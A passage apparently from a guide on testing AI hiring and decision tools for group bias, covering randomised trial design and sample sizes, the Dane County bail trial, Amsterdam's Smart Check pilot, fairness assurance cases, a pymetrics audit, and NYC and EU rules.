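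Critics can also object that drug trials are a poor model for bias testing because they have often left people out. From 1977 to 1993, FDA guidance kept most women who could become pregnant out of early trials, and a manufacturer could follow the 2013 oximeter guidance with only two dark-skinned volunteers. Testers can respond by copying the corrected version, with minimum numbers for each group, and making no claims about groups they did not test. This is easier with stored CVs than in medicine, because testers can add 500 more from group B without exposing anyone to a drug.

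Finally, trials take time and money. Lipnick and colleagues expect that only one or two manufacturers could soon run the 150-person oximeter study, which might raise prices and leave some patients unable to get oximeters. They suggest adjusting the sample size as results come in. Belenguer answers the general complaint that regulation slows innovation with two examples. DuPont's pollution from making Teflon cost the company about a billion dollars, which shows that skipping safety checks can be expensive. Companies also developed Covid-19 vaccines in record time under strict regulation, which shows that regulators can move fast in an emergency. These examples don't show that four stages of testing are worth the time and money for a CV screener.

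Delay can also harm the people the tests are meant to protect. If recruiters working alone find 70% of the qualified people in B and the screener would find 80%, for every 1,000 people who apply from B during the delay, 30 qualified people lose an interview. An employer that believed these figures would have a strong reason to skip the later stages, but few employers have ever measured what share of qualified applicants their recruiters find without the software.

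## Running randomised trials and pilots

A randomised trial assigns people or decision-makers by chance to a group that uses the AI system or to a comparison group. An employer can run one to compare how well its recruiters do with and without CV-screening software. The trial shows who gets an interview in each group, after recruiters have followed or overridden any output they saw, whereas tests of the model alone show only which CVs it selects.

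The comparison can change the meaning of a gap. Take the hiring process in which 72% of qualified applicants in A and 60% in B reached an interview. If recruiters working alone would have interviewed 70% and 50%, the screener narrowed a 20-point gap to 12. If they would have interviewed 70% and 66%, it widened a 4-point gap to 12. In both cases,

change in the gap = effect on A − effect on B

so an employer that wants to know whether the screener made hiring less equal has to estimate its effect on each group.

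### Designing the trial

The comparison arm should be whatever staff do now, over the same months. Comparing this year's results with last year's would mix the effect of the screener with any change in applicants or vacancies.

The employer then chooses what to randomise:

| Unit | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The recruiter sees the score for half of her applicants, chosen by chance | What she learns from the scores may affect how she treats the other half |
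| Decision-maker | Some recruiters see every score and others see none | Recruiters differ, so the trial needs many of them |
| Site | Some offices use the screener and others don't | Few employers have enough offices |

The main outcome should not depend on the screener's opinion. Counting how often recruiters agree with the score would measure how readily they defer to it. Interviewers can judge candidates more fairly if they don't know which arm of the trial each candidate came from.

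Recruiters in both arms will still reject people whose ability nobody then tests. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that randomisation solves part of this problem. Chance forms the two arms, so about the same share of applicants, q, should be qualified in each. The share of wrong decisions in either arm is

errors = q − share selected + 2 × share selected but unqualified

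Nobody knows q, but it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one arm's error rate from the other's. Suppose recruiters alone select 40% of applicants, and 12% of all applicants are selected but unqualified. With the screener, the figures are 42% and 10%. The screener has cut errors by 6 percentage points and raised the number of qualified people selected from 28 to 32 per 100 applicants. But the true positive rate still depends on q, so the employer can't tell whether it rose from 56% to 64% or from 70% to 80%, and must assess a sample of rejected applicants before it can test a margin on that rate. The method also assumes that showing recruiters the score affects the outcome only through their decisions. If recruiters told candidates about high scores and those candidates became more confident at interview, the calculation would be wrong.

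Before the trial starts, the employer should put a dated copy of the plan on a public register. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) registered the large hiring trial in *Voice AI and Job Interviews* this way, with an analysis plan attached. One version of their entry dates from August 2025, five months after the trial's listed start. Researchers can have good reasons to revise an entry, but readers should compare the versions to see whether the outcomes or groups changed.

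### Why group differences need larger trials

A trial large enough to show that a screener works is usually too small to show whether it works equally well for two groups. Let N be the number of people in the trial, half in each arm, and σ² the variance of the outcome. The overall effect is the difference between two averages, each from N/2 people, so its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

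If A and B each make up half of the trial, the effect within either group rests on half as many people and has a variance of 8σ²/N. Subtracting one group's effect from the other's adds the two variances:

8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N

This is four times the variance of the overall effect, so detecting a difference of the same size takes four times as many people.

Suppose recruiters alone interview 60% of qualified applicants. A trial needs about 710 qualified applicants for an 80% chance of detecting that the screener raises this to 70%. If the screener instead adds 15 points in group A and 5 in group B, and the groups are the same size, the trial needs about 2,810 to detect that 10-point difference, or four times as many. It needs about 11,200 to detect a 5-point difference. If B makes up only a tenth of the trial, detecting a difference between the groups takes about 11 times as many applicants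 as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

Some analysts test each group separately and compare which effects are significant, which can suggest that the screener helps only one group when the data don't support that. If the screener adds 10 points in group A and 7 in group B, each with a standard error of 4 points, the effect is significant in A but not in B. The difference between the effects is 3 points, with a standard error of 5.7, so the data give no good reason to think that the effects differ.

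### A trial in a Wisconsin court

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers randomised bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In half of them, the court official saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, along with a recommendation either to release the arrested person without payment or to demand cash bail. The score uses age and criminal history but not race or sex.

In the final results, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), officials moved modestly towards the recommendations when they saw the score. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, they released 45% without payment when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But overall, 28% of people whose scores officials saw and 27% of the others went on to commit new crimes. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures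 of racial fairness didn't change significantly.

The researchers' best guess is that the score sorted people poorly by risk and that bail seldom changes behaviour. They estimate that requiring people to pay bail would prevent misbehaviour by only about 5% of those arrested. Even a perfect score could not have made much difference to the others through bail decisions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from partway through the trial and found that the score didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. For missed court dates and new violent crime, following the recommendation automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made, mostly by demanding bail from people who would have caused no trouble. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found signs that the score made the judge more lenient with women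 at every level of risk and stricter with men it rated risky, which would have widened an existing gap between the sexes. The same analysis found no substantial effect on racial differences.

The racial result is less reassuring than it sounds. Judges demanded cash bail in about a quarter of the 1,891 cases, and 53% of the people were white, so the 95% margin of error around any change in the racial gap in cash bail is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. The full trial was larger, but Griffin and colleagues' summary gives no figures by race, so readers can't work out how large a change the trial could have missed.

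Effects in other courts have been similarly small. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research on criminal justice and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### How decision-makers distort a trial

The design of a trial may itself make an effect look small. In the early Dane County data, one judge decided every case and saw the score only for even-numbered ones. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that people like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a score only half the time may largely ignore it. They model three influences on how often a decision-maker follows advice:

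- Exposure: she follows it more often if she sees it in more of her cases.
- Capacity: she follows it less often as more cases come with a recommendation to act, because she can act on only so many.
- Trust: she follows it less often after seeing it make mistakes.

Suppose a recruiter's interview rate would rise by 20 percentage points if she always followed the screener, but when she disagrees with it, she follows it more often if more of her applications come with scores. In a trial that shows her half of the scores, she follows it in 50% of disagreements, and the measured effect is 10 points. In full use, she would follow it in 80% of disagreements, and the effect would be 16 points, so the trial understates the effect of full use. Limited interview capacity can have the opposite influence. A recruiter with five interview slots a week may run out of slots when every application has a score,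 so a trial that hides half of the scores can overstate the effect.

Recruiters' trust in the screener could affect groups differently. If the screener's precision is lower for group B, recruiters may come to discount candidates from that group, and a short trial may end before this happens.

Raji and Liu tested their models by reassigning the Dane County cases to imaginary judges. Changing how the scores were distributed among these judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women and very little for white men. The simulations assume that judges behave as the models predict, so they show how misleading a trial's results could be, but not that the Dane County results were misleading. Non-white women were also only 8% of the cases, and estimates for small groups are unstable. Still, the original researchers' check for spillover between cases can't rule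 out the problem, because it varied only the order of the cases, and the judge saw half of the scores whatever the order.

One remedy is to randomise recruiters, so that each sees all of the scores or none. The cost is a larger sample, because applicants who share a recruiter also share her habits. The number of people needed for the overall effect is multiplied by

1 + (applicants per recruiter − 1) × share of variation due to recruiters

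With 100 applicants per recruiter and 5% of the variation in decisions due to differences between recruiters, the design effect is nearly six. The comparison between groups A and B is less affected, because each recruiter sees both groups and her general strictness cancels out. An employer with enough recruiters could add a third set who see half of the scores, to test directly whether exposure to the scores matters.

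### Trials of AI interviews

Researchers who study hiring have recently run some of the largest trials, mostly of software that interviews applicants. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials run with the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the researchers work. In the first, 1,108 people completed an AI interview, and whether a recruiter saw the resulting report was random. Each recruiter saw reports for either all of their candidates or none, which avoids the exposure problem. Hiring managers who didn't know about the experiment then interviewed the shortlisted candidates and passed 46% of those shortlisted with the report and 29% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 34 percentage points.

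The second trial randomised 34,493 people when they applied for a junior engineering job. The pass rate among shortlisted candidates was 20 percentage points higher in the AI arm, but the confidence interval includes zero. About 75% of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it. The pass rates are therefore evidence about the quality of recruiters' shortlists, not about applicants' chances of getting a job. The headline results also don't compare men with women or one ethnic group with another.

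Dropouts can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply, 60 of the men and 40 of the women complete the interview, and half of the finishers in each group get an offer. The offer rate is the same for men and women who finish, but 30% of all the men who applied get offers, compared with 20% of the women. The analyst should count everyone from the moment of randomisation, whether or not they finished.

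Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomised about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs to a recorded interview that AI would assess, a live online interview or no interview. According to Aka and colleagues, requiring the AI-assessed interview cut the share who continued by about 53%, and it deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. But Avery and colleagues found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that they did not find in the AI's. A test of the scoring alone would therefore have favoured the AI and missed the women who had dropped out.

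In a registered trial described in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that, in a survey, these applicants reported half as much gender discrimination. That is encouraging, but offer rates for men and women would be better evidence than applicants' impressions.

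### What medical trials leave out

Medicine has the longest experience with trials of AI, but few of those trials can show whether a system is fair. *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana, Shung and colleagues, 2022) found 41 trials. Of these, 38 (93%) did not analyse the system's errors, and only 11 reported participants' race or ethnicity. The median trial had 294 participants, and in the 11 that reported race, a median of 21% were from underrepresented minorities. A trial with those medians, split into two equal arms, would have about 31 minority patients in each. If half of them recovered, the estimated effect on minority patients would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

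CONSORT-AI, a set of reporting rules that medical researchers published in September 2020, covers some of the missing information. Under these rules, researchers should report how they handled poor-quality input data, how they identified and analysed errors, and whether others can get access to the system. None of the 41 trials met all 11 criteria that Plana and colleagues checked, though some were older than the rules.

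Reporting has since improved in some respects. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 trials published after the rules and found that the median report met 90% of them. Reports still often left out the version of the algorithm, without which a reader can't tell whether the trial covered the product now on sale. Only 3 of the 52 journals that published the trials endorsed or required the rules. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found that reports of 35 trials often gave too little detail about how researchers would find and analyse errors.

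An employer can use CONSORT-AI as a checklist, although it was written for medicine. The employer should add a table for each group showing how many people entered each arm, dropped out, reached an interview and got a job, and how often recruiters overrode the screener to advance or reject someone.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran a live pilot without a randomised comparison. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of real problems and avoid bias. It gave journalists unusual access to the model and to results by group.

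The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and excluded sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, one of the news organisations involved, points out two weaknesses in these data. The city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation, and more than half of the training cases carried it, although caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

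The city defined fairness as an equal share of wrongly flagged people among all the applicants in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports obtained these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
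| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but among people who needed no investigation, they were 70% more likely. The city's measure shows a smaller gap because its denominator includes people who did need investigation, and there were more of them in the non-Dutch group. The last row shows the reverse, with flags more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had the opposite pattern and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

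To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among cases that didn't. The gap by nationality nearly disappeared on the city's measure, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did a gap that the city had not examined, between parents and other applicants.

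In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, had already advised the city to stop. It argued that an experiment on everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables in response and went ahead.

The model processed nearly 1,600 applications in the live pilot in spring and summer 2023. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding cases that warranted investigation. A cut-off set too low for ordinary applicants was probably part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the bias reversed.

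A city website, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The published figures aren't enough to determine which account is right, partly because the sources disagree about what the pilot compared. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening. The city's entry in a public register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, suggests how both descriptions could be true. Staff checked applications after the model flagged them, but did not separately screen all applications.

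Chance might also explain some of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate is 22% higher, but the gap of 2.2 percentage points is within the margin of error of about 3 points. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the women's rate would still be 22% higher, but the gap would be just large enough to be statistically significant.

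In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The work had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Applications went back to the caseworkers. The city's analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

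Stopping was reasonable, since the city had promised not to discriminate and had no evidence that it was keeping the promise. But it could have learned more for the same money by having caseworkers and the model screen every application separately, then sending everyone flagged by either to investigators who didn't know the source of the flag. That would have shown whether the model or the caseworkers wrongly flagged more women among the same applicants. Randomly assigning each application to one or the other would also have worked, but detecting a 5-percentage-point change in the gap between the sexes would have taken about 5,300 applications if roughly 12% were wrongly flagged.

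### Ethics

Doctors consider it ethical to randomise patients when there is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. An AI trial needs equipoise for each group as well as on average. If paired tests have already shown that a screener marks down applicants with surnames common in group B, the employer knows enough to fix it, and a trial would only expose applicants to a known wrong. Equipoise can also end partway through, so whoever can stop the screener should see the results by group during the trial.

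Consent to a trial raises the same doubt as consent to the use of sensitive data, and someone who needs welfare can't even apply elsewhere. An employer running a trial should tell every applicant about it and let them opt out without the recruiter finding out. The employer can do this and still keep people unaware of which arm they are in, as Ben-Michael and colleagues' method requires.

Participants also need to be chosen fairly. Testing first on welfare applicants because they are easy to experiment on puts the risk on people whom a mistake would hurt most. Leaving a group out is also unfair if the employer later uses the system on them. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, add that field experiments affect real people, so researchers have a duty to them to design the experiment well enough to learn something. A trial too small to give an answer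 about group B fails that standard, because it uses the group's members without helping them.

### When a trial misleads or is impossible

A trial can give misleading results when applicants compete for the same places. Suppose a recruiter has 20 interviews to give and sees scores for half of the applicants. If good scores make her more likely to choose someone, some applicants with scores will get interviews that would otherwise have gone to applicants without them. Comparing the two groups will then overstate the effect of showing scores, because the difference includes the interviews that the second group lost. Randomising by vacancy, so that the recruiter sees scores for all of a vacancy's applicants or for none, avoids this if few people apply for more than one vacancy.

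A result of "no effect" also needs careful interpretation. There may have been no effect in Dane County because bail rarely changes what people do, in which case a fairer or more accurate score would have produced the same result. The employer should therefore measure who gets interviews as well as later job performance, because a lost interview is a harm even if the average performance of new staff doesn't change. Even a good result doesn't show that the screener is just, since it may treat B better than prejudiced recruiters did and still treat B unjustly.

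A randomised trial isn't always possible. A small employer may have one recruiter and 50 applicants, or a law may require the same procedure for everyone. If an organisation has to introduce a system everywhere, it can draw lots for the order in which offices start, then compare offices that have the system with offices still waiting for it. Researchers have also studied gradual introductions that weren't randomised, and compared cases just above and below an algorithm's cut-off. These two methods need stronger assumptions than randomised ones. Offices that volunteer to go first may have more careful managers, and people near a cut-off may not be typical of the rest. An employer with only 50 applicants can't get a useful estimate for each group from any design, so it has to review each rejection by hand.

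## Presenting the evidence and having it checked

By now the employer has a written definition, a list of harms, test results and trial reports, each with its own warnings. An outsider reading these documents would struggle to see which result supports which claim, or what is missing. An assurance case sets out the argument that connects them, which also gives critics specific claims to challenge. Their scrutiny is needed because the people who write the case usually want the system to pass.

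### The parts of an assurance case

Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, take the safety case, which engineers use to argue that dangerous equipment is safe enough, and adapt it to claims about fairness. Their method, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), has three basic parts:

- The top claim states what the developer wants others to believe, such as "this tool is fair".
- Supporting claims break the top claim into properties that somebody can check. "The tool does not discriminate against patients" is still too vague, so the developer divides it again, for instance into claims about particular groups of patients.
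- Evidence supports the lowest claims. It can be a test result, a survey of users or the minutes of a meeting.

A full case also records the setting in which the claims hold, the untested assumptions, and the counter-arguments. Most importantly, it explains why the evidence supports the claims. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who reports that a diagnostic tool is 98% accurate and concludes that it is safe to use. The tool was right about all 98 patients from one group and wrong about both patients from another, so the figure is correct but doesn't show that the tool is safe.

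Doubts also accumulate, so a case in which every part looks solid can still have a fairly weak conclusion. Suppose a top claim depends on five supporting claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and if they are not, it could be as low as 75%.

### Two unfinished clinical cases

Kaas and colleagues try the method on a tool from the University of York that predicts which people with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Its developers started with 476,000 patient records from the Bradford area, kept 42,000 of them, and used the 20 measurements that appeared most often. They then combined the predictions of four models. Kaas and colleagues divide the tool's life into 12 stages, from planning to withdrawal, and ask what a fairness case would have to show at each. Three of their questions go well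 beyond statistics:

- The developers filled in missing measurements with the average for other patients. They would have to justify this, because if clinics recorded weight less often for one group, the average would mostly describe everyone else.
- Clinicians need to know how much authority the tool has. It might count as a second opinion from a junior colleague or from a senior one, and a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong might face punishment.
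- Somebody has to watch for faults once the tool is in use. Adding this to clinicians' work without giving them time for it could be unfair to them, even if it protects patients.

The example also does not yet support the claim that the tool treats different patients equally well. The developers measured accuracy and Cohen's kappa, which is agreement with the true outcome beyond what chance would produce, because their software reports both by default. Kaas and colleagues object that such a choice needs a justification. A more basic problem is that neither figure compares groups of patients unless somebody calculates it separately for each group.

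Burr and colleagues give an example of such a gap in a partly drawn case for software that measures scarring in images of the heart. The diagram has six supporting claims and three pieces of evidence: a study of whether results can be reproduced, a standard procedure for users, and the public code with its licence. One claim is that the software does not discriminate between groups of patients. The developers balanced their training images by sex, with 42% from women, but acknowledge they lack the data to check accuracy for other groups. They also keep retraining the model, so any check would soon be out of date. The two clinical cases show that the method makes missing evidence easy to find, but not that it can establish fairness.

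### A short case for the CV screener

Suppose the vendor has hidden surnames from the screener, called the result version 3.1 and repeated the earlier tests. The employer wants to make this claim:

> Over the next twelve months, using version 3.1 to fill clerical posts will not unjustly disadvantage qualified applicants from group A or group B.

The claim rests on three assumptions. Next year's applicants will resemble the people in the tests, the vendor will not change the model, and the published job requirements are themselves fair. People in B who never had access to training may reject the last of these, and the employer needs a separate case for it. With invented results, the supporting claims might look like this:

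| Supporting claim | Evidence | Counter-argument | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessors judged ability equally well in A and B | Their ratings matched a work test about equally well in both groups | The work test may favour people who already know the software | Supported, with a doubt on record |
| The screener's true positive rates differ by at most 5 points | 2,280 qualified applicants per group; a gap of 1.0 point (90% interval −0.9 to 2.9) | Many of the CVs came from other employers | Supported |
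| Surnames do not affect decisions | 2,000 pairs of CVs; no decision changed | Other details can reveal a person's group | Supported for surnames only |
| No other version does the job about as well with a smaller gap | The vendor compared 40 versions on stored CVs | Nobody tried replacing the CV with a typing test | Supported for systems that use CVs |
| Qualified people in A and B reach interviews at rates within 5 points | In one office, 72 of 100 in A and 41 of 60 in B | The sample is far too small | Not supported |

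The last claim fails because its 90% interval runs from about 9 points in B's favour to 16 points in A's. The observed gap of 3.7 points did not trigger the 10-point condition for stopping limited use, but that does not make the stage a success. The condition is meant to catch disasters, and the true gap could still be large. Even if the true gap were zero, supporting a 5-point margin would take about 1,440 qualified applicants from each group, which means about 4,800 applicants from B.

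Since the top claim is about hiring and not just software, it fails too. The employer can fall back on something narrower:

> For clerical posts, version 3.1 selects qualified applicants from groups A and B at rates within 5 percentage points of each other. The employer has not shown that its recruiters then interview them at similar rates. This claim expires after twelve months, or sooner if the vendor changes the model.

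### Arguing towards a wanted conclusion

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and missed the danger it should have revealed.

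The same mistake is easy to make in a fairness case, because its writers start from the conclusion, look for claims that would support it, and then look for evidence for those claims. Burr and colleagues quote a working group on assurance cases, which concedes that writers seldom argue against their own claim as an opposing lawyer would. They also mention research on safety cases in health care, where teams lacked time and skills and the quality of cases varied. Some cases can uncover facts that senior managers would rather not know because they could be held liable for them.

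Burr and colleagues recommend publishing the case so that critics can expose a weak or selective argument. This is good advice, but they accept that privacy and trade secrets will limit what companies publish, and critics can only challenge what they can see. A vendor that ran ten tests and reported only the best one would produce a diagram with no visible gap. Besides setting its margins in advance, the employer should therefore list every test it ran and pay somebody outside the hiring team to write the counter-arguments, because an employer that writes its own will tend to choose objections it can answer.

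### A hiring vendor under outside examination

Even an honest case depends on what its authors choose to measure, as records from the hiring company pymetrics show. Its clients ask applicants to play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. It then recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5, which was 58% of applicants for an average position. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because an average position attracted about 2,400 applications and recruiters could not read them all.

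The researchers obtained 4,197,168 applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, well above four-fifths, so the pooled results looked acceptable. Staff at pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in their own study.

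But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, and pooling can hide gaps. Suppose one job selects 60 of 100 people from A and 40 of 100 from B, while another does the reverse. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but together they select 100 of 200 people from each group. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested positions separately, counting adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant:

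| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The counts of positions are corrected for chance, since testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance alone. Without that correction, 136 positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants. When the groups were also split by sex, the share of applications sent to positions with adverse impact on the applicant's group rose to 43.8% for Black women. Part of that increase may arise because each group is compared with the one with the highest selection rate among eight groups instead of four.

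Choosing the most selected group after seeing the results makes a gap easier to find, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because the same method found adverse impact on white applicants in only 4 of 877 positions.

The missing records are a more serious weakness. Race was missing for 59.8% of applicants, and 974 of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers expect that they have undercounted the people affected, and they are probably right. The 10.6% figure could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force. Adverse impact also does not prove unlawful discrimination. The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, and could not tell whether pymetrics could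 have built a less discriminatory model. The data come from games played up to 2022, not from the CV readers and language models that employers use now.

### People whom every model rejected

Bommasani and colleagues also followed individuals who applied for several jobs. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got no recommendation. Far more people, 35,712, applied to four positions, and 10% of them got no recommendation. If every position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants and the decisions had been independent, that figure would have been 0.418⁴, or about 3%.

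The excess does not show that the models were wrong about anyone. Some people suit more jobs than others, and pymetrics reused the same game results for up to 330 days. For comparison, the researchers analyzed the invented applications from Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment and found about as many across-the-board rejections as independent decisions would produce. They suggest that dependence on a single vendor explains the difference. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates.

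A simulation gives better evidence of what an applicant could do to avoid being rejected everywhere. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 939 people through 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each person. But when the simulated applicants applied only for jobs linked to the ones they had really chosen, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

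### New York City's audit law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law doesn't require testing for age or disability bias. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can still comply by publishing it, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

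The city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor combined data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official example appears to merge all the data before calculating the ratios. Pymetrics could have used that method to publish a ratio of 0.90 even though 82 positions failed.

Few employers seem to publish anything. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each one decides whether its software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. The researchers call this result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

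The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a software company's website, reports that city officials found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. It also reports that the city received two complaints in two years, and that operators correctly directed three of the 12 test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line.

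Two complaints are poor evidence that applicants were content, because many would not have known that software had screened them, and those who did might not have got a complaint through. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how such tools affect employees.

### The EU AI Act and the draft standard on bias

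The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk recruitment tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet know how well companies will comply. Older guides and Bommasani and colleagues' paper give the earlier date.

The provider of a CV screener will have to document its data, tests and risks, and keep these records ready for the authorities. In most cases it will also judge for itself whether it has met the requirements. Napolitano notes that a provider can even declare that its system isn't high-risk. Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on people's rights before they start using them. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that these checks begin on the same date. But they apply mainly to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, lenders and some insurers, so a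 private company hiring clerks isn't covered.

The draft standard prEN 18283 would supply much of the missing detail. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, dates the English version to November 2026. The provider would have to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU Charter, justify a metric for each risk, and fix tolerances before testing. It would record all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. Napolitano reports that the provider would also have to show that the system is acceptable, instead of leaving others to show that it isn't. This requirement follows the logic of an equivalence test and is a great improvement on New York's bare ratios.

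The draft would require providers to test the data and the system's output, but would only recommend testing the system's effects in the real world. Version 3.1 could therefore pass without anybody finding out whether recruiters interview qualified people from B. According to DIN, the standard covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", read in the context of the AI Act. The Act and discrimination law still limit what a company may accept, but an employer that is content with a gap has some room to write a specification that doesn't count it as unwanted.

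Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The people who write the standard therefore settle questions that legislators left open. According to *Standardised bias?*, they can either decide the moral questions themselves, which they arguably lack the legitimacy to do, or seek a consensus that may be impossible. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent.

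| | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act, with the draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the screener | An independent auditor | Usually the provider |
| Which groups | Sex, and race or ethnicity | Groups at risk, starting from the EU Charter's list |
| Pass mark | None | One that the provider sets and justifies in advance |
| What applicants can see | A summary of the audit | Not the bias profile |
| Known compliance | 18 audits found among 391 employers | None yet; duties start in December 2027 |

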